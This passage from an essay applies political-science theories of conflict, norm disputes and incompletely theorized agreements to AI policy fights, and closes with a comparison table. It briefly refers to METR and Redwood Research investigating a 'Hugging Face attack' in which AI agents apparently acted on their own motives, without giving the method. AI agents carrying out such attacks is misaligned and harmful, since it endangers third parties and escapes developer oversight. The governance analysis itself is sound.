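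The samples are also small. Lange, in *Changes in Policy Beliefs Since Adoption of the Northwest Forest Plan*, interviewed 20 people with long experience of national forest policy in the Pacific Northwest, where conflict was intermediate and scientific information was plentiful. Because the study covered only one level of conflict, it can't show that people would have learned less at another. Koebele (2016) interviewed 28 participants in a collaborative water management process, but used the interviews to develop hypotheses for others to test.

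In *Coalitions, Science, and Belief Change* (2009), Weible and Sabatier compared questionnaires from people involved in environmental policy at Lake Tahoe in 1984, when the coalitions were openly hostile, and in 2001, when they were working together. The rivals' beliefs had moved closer. This fits the prediction that intense conflict prevents learning, but many other things had changed in those 17 years. Committees of the Nordic Council of Ministers, where officials and experts from several countries meet, fit the prediction less well. Their members learned more when the committees did not split into coalitions at all.

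The prediction also risks being circular, because an observer who sees opponents learning can always call their conflict intermediate. It means little unless someone measures the level of conflict separately. The ECPR, a European association of political scientists, has offered a seminar on one way to measure it, using how far apart the parties' positions are, how threatened they feel and how willing they are to compromise.

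By those measures, METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was an intermediate conflict. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI threatened the other's existence, and both had the skills to read the agents' transcripts. Yet even under these nearly ideal conditions, OpenAI only partly accepted the researchers' account of what had motivated the agents. Opponents in an ordinary legislative hearing will therefore probably not learn much.

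The fight between the two AI super PACs over a congressional primary in New York was far more intense. But no forum required experts to answer one another, and there is no sign that either side learned anything about AI safety from the other.

*Theorizing democratic conflicts beyond agonism* (August and Westphal, 2024) describes how conflicts escalate. An outside threat makes a group more united, and the group then drives out its doubters and becomes more hostile. Its opponents feel threatened and do the same. Each side also recruits allies, whose money and people keep the conflict going. A conflict can intensify, as goals become more radical, or spread to new people and topics. When the public joined the AI dispute, the dispute mainly spread rather than intensified, since most of the newcomers wanted to talk about data centres.

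Other forces calm conflicts down. People get tired, money runs out, and lawsuits take up both sides' energy for years. Conflicts also calm down when opponents on one question are allies on another. August and Westphal admit that researchers have barely studied how democratic conflicts subside, so they draw much of this from research on wars, protests and small groups.

AI disputes have many of these cross-cutting ties. Anthropic funded one super PAC and OpenAI's president funded an opposing one, but both companies promised to let in outside evaluators. Employees of rival developers signed the same statement about pacing, and Republicans disagree with one another about state laws. These ties make it harder for two hostile camps to form. But close ties can make a conflict worse when someone feels betrayed, and the three safety researchers OpenAI fired are now among its sharpest critics.

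### Whether the rule itself is in question

In *Things we lost in the fire* (2013), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish two kinds of dispute over international norms, which are shared expectations about how states should behave. The parties may disagree about how a norm applies to a situation or about whether it is valid at all. For example, a government that denies its interrogations amount to torture is disputing how the ban on torture applies, while one that says torture is sometimes right is disputing whether the ban is valid.

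Arguments about a norm's application can strengthen it, because all participants treat the norm as binding and the answers make it clearer. Prolonged arguments about its validity often weaken it. *International Norm Disputes* (2023), a later book from the same research programme, tests this on six cases. Four are recent: the ban on torture, the responsibility to protect people from atrocities, the duty to prosecute international crimes, and the moratorium on commercial whaling. The other two are historical disputes over privateering and the transatlantic slave trade.

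Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their validity, and to hold when challengers disputed only their application, unless that dispute became permanent. In the recent cases, challengers turned against the norm itself when they thought the institutions behind it had treated them unfairly. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered. Some norms ought to weaken, and one of the six cases, the slave trade, is an example.

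Unfair treatment also helps explain why some challenges spread. *Contestation from Within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) compares African objections to the duty to prosecute with American objections to the ban on torture. The African objections became more radical and grew into a broader challenge to international criminal justice, while the American ones did not spread to the rest of the human rights system. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the far more hierarchical institutions around the duty to prosecute, which caused more frustration.

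Six cases are a small sample, and they involve states, which can make international law in a way companies usually can't. A challenger can also attack a rule's validity while seeming to discuss only how it applies. For example, a government can praise the ban on torture but define torture so narrowly that it can still do most of what the ban forbids. A developer could do the same with the phrase "catastrophic risk".

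Two AI disputes fit the pattern well. Meta complained that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models went beyond the AI Act. That dispute was about how to apply the act, and the act's duties for those models started on time. xAI asked a federal court to block Colorado's AI Act entirely, and the state legislature replaced that law before the court ruled.

Two other conflicts don't fit this pattern. European companies mostly disputed the timing and workability of the EU's duties for high-risk AI, rather than whether to have them, and still won a 16-month delay for some uses. The Trump administration has challenged the states' authority to regulate AI at all, yet Illinois passed its audit law seven months after the president's executive order. Political power explains these outcomes better than the type of argument does. The administration lacked the votes in Congress and, as of late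 November, the court rulings it needed for its challenge to succeed, while critics of Colorado's law had a sympathetic governor.

Disputes over company policies can shift very quickly from whether a company kept a promise to whether the promise should stand. In 2025, Anthropic and its critics disagreed about whether it had kept a promise in its safety policy. Nine months later, Anthropic rejected its promise to pause. A company can abandon a rule it wrote by publishing a new version, while a state that abandons an international norm has to face other states that still hold it.

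If fairness matters to AI companies as it did to states, legislators have a practical reason to listen to developers that did not help draft a law. A small company that thinks OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the law to suit themselves is more likely to demand its repeal than to dispute a detail such as a deadline.

### Adversaries and enemies

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe believes that democracies can't eliminate conflict and shouldn't try. She wants opponents to see each other as adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them, rather than as enemies to destroy or silence. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree deeply about what these mean. Mouffe calls this a "conflictual consensus".

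Mouffe also thinks people become attached to democracy by taking sides within it, and lose that attachment when the main parties offer no real alternatives. By that reasoning, quiet agreement between developers and governments on AI rules could do harm even if the rules were good, because people who disagreed would have nobody to support.

August and Westphal find Mouffe's distinction between adversaries and enemies too vague to use. They say she never determines what separates the two or how people turn from one into the other. She also overlooks that the processes that create loyalty can create enemies too. For example, a campaign might unite its supporters by describing AI executives as people who gamble recklessly with human lives. The campaign gains committed members, but they may then see any compromise with those executives as treason.

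Other critics object that she neglects unequal power. In *The Misguided Search for the Political* (2014), Lois McNay argues that theorists like Mouffe pay too little attention to the social conditions that keep disadvantaged people out of politics. Being recognized as an adversary does little for someone who lacks the time, money or confidence to fight. Even if a job applicant rejected by an AI screening tool and the company that built it respect each other, only the company has lobbyists to influence the rules.

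Mouffe's defenders can reply that power is central to her work. In her view, every political order rests on power and excludes somebody, and adversaries fight over exactly that. She would add that open conflict exposes the inequality between parties that a consensus would conceal. This answers the charge that she ignores power, but it doesn't explain how people who lack the means to take part are supposed to start.

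Weaker groups may have to break the rules of polite debate and behave like enemies for a while before anyone treats them as legitimate adversaries. August and Westphal make this point against the theorist James Tully, who wants opponents to settle conflicts through dialogue. The American civil rights movement, for example, needed civil disobedience to put racial inequality on the political agenda.

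The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest AI case of failed recognition. The department treated the company as a threat to the country by designating it a supply chain risk instead of just buying elsewhere. Anthropic was the weaker side, but it could still go to court and sell to other customers, options that most people affected by AI don't have.

Anthropic's terms with METR are an example of recognition, because each side has accepted that the other may disagree with it. But good relations can soften criticism, as the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack admitted. An evaluator who saw OpenAI as an enemy would have avoided that problem, but probably wouldn't have had the transcripts.

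Bird (2025), in *How Not to Be a Realist*, thinks that theorists who equate politics with contest may be under an ideological illusion themselves. Much of the work on AI safety rules is more routine than a contest, such as deciding what an incident report should contain, which people have to do together even if they agree on little else.

### Agreeing on the measure and not the reason

Such people often make what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which the parties agree on a practical result without agreeing on the principles behind it. Two judges may reach the same verdict for different reasons, and the countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights never agreed on where those rights came from.

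In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) worry about a split between researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who study the possible dangers of much more advanced systems. They recommend setting a theoretical disagreement about AI policy aside when it looks impossible to resolve soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. For instance, both groups could support a rule against AI-generated disinformation, one to protect the next election and the other because a confused society would handle a later crisis badly.

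Stix and Maas argue that experts influence policy more when they present a united front. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003, and Stix and Maas think the field lost a chance to encourage responsible development. Both examples are brief, and the missile defence scientists may have succeeded because they had a better case or better luck, not because they were united.

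The proposal is also harder to apply to opponents than to colleagues. Both groups of researchers wanted responsible AI policy, but a developer and a safety group may have opposite interests in whether a model goes on sale, and they can't set those interests aside for long.

The main objection to such agreements is that the dispute they hide comes back. Stix and Maas largely concede this. They call the agreements a stopgap and warn that they may break down suddenly, because nobody has worked out where the agreement ends. An early deal on one policy may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. If the parties agree only on a vague principle, such as responsible development, they stop discussing their differences and still have no usable rule.

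Audits could revive a dispute in this way. A developer that wants a certificate and a safety group that wants grounds for stopping a release can cooperate until an auditor finds weak safeguards a week before a launch. If the law requires an audit but doesn't cover what happens after a bad result, they will then have their original argument with much less time to resolve it.

Something similar happened with the White House accord. It did not address the pace of development and named no testing method, so companies that disagreed about slowing down could all sign it. Within two months, critics were accusing OpenAI of retreating from Sam Altman's promise on access for evaluators. The dispute had returned in a narrower form, with people now arguing about what evaluators could see rather than whether Meta and xAI should have evaluators at all. An agreement that temporarily hides a dispute can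 still be worthwhile if the parties resume the dispute from a better position.

Disagreements surface even when public bodies and outside groups formally cooperate to solve problems. *A systematic review of conflict within collaborative governance* (Torfing, Payandeh and colleagues, 2025) drew on 62 studies of how this happens. As a remedy, Stix and Maas suggest agreeing on something specific, such as a certification scheme with named tests. That moves some of the argument to an earlier stage, when the parties can still change the text.

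### When the conditions pull apart

Conditions that help opponents learn can differ from those that help a weaker side win. The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws ended an intense dispute over whether states should have such laws. That dispute was a bad kind of conflict by the standards of Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith, and of Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, but its outcome preserved the states' power to pass the safety laws that followed. A calm expert forum might have taught the senators more, but the moratorium could have become law in the meantime.

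A negotiator who makes a dispute easier to compromise on can also weaken the rule. For example, two sides that start by arguing about whether to fine a company can move on to the size of the fine, which is usually progress. But opponents of the rule can then keep bargaining until the fine is too small to restrain anyone, even though the rule's validity is no longer in dispute.

The table lists signs an observer could look for during a dispute. The last column marks where one condition works against another.

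| Condition | Signs that it holds | AI case that fits | AI case that doesn't | Where it conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parties can split the difference | Offers differ in dates, amounts or thresholds, and both sides expect to bargain again | State audit duties | A ban on using AI to build its successor | With the strength of the rule: a halfway deal may protect nobody |
| Conflict is intermediate | Both sides examine the same evidence, feel only moderately threatened and will compromise on details | METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI | The New York congressional primary | With unequal power: weaker groups may have to escalate to be heard |
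| The dispute is about application | Challengers propose another reading or timetable and don't seek repeal | Meta's objections to the EU code | xAI's lawsuit in Colorado | With recognition: people whom a rule shuts out may have good reason to reject it |
| Each side recognises the other | Critics can publish, sue or refuse without punishment | Anthropic's terms with METR | The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label | With learning: good relations may soften criticism |
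| The parties agree on measures without agreeing on reasons | The text names a specific duty and a starting date | Illinois's annual audits | The White House accord | With intermediate conflict: an early deal may end the argument before it produces evidence |
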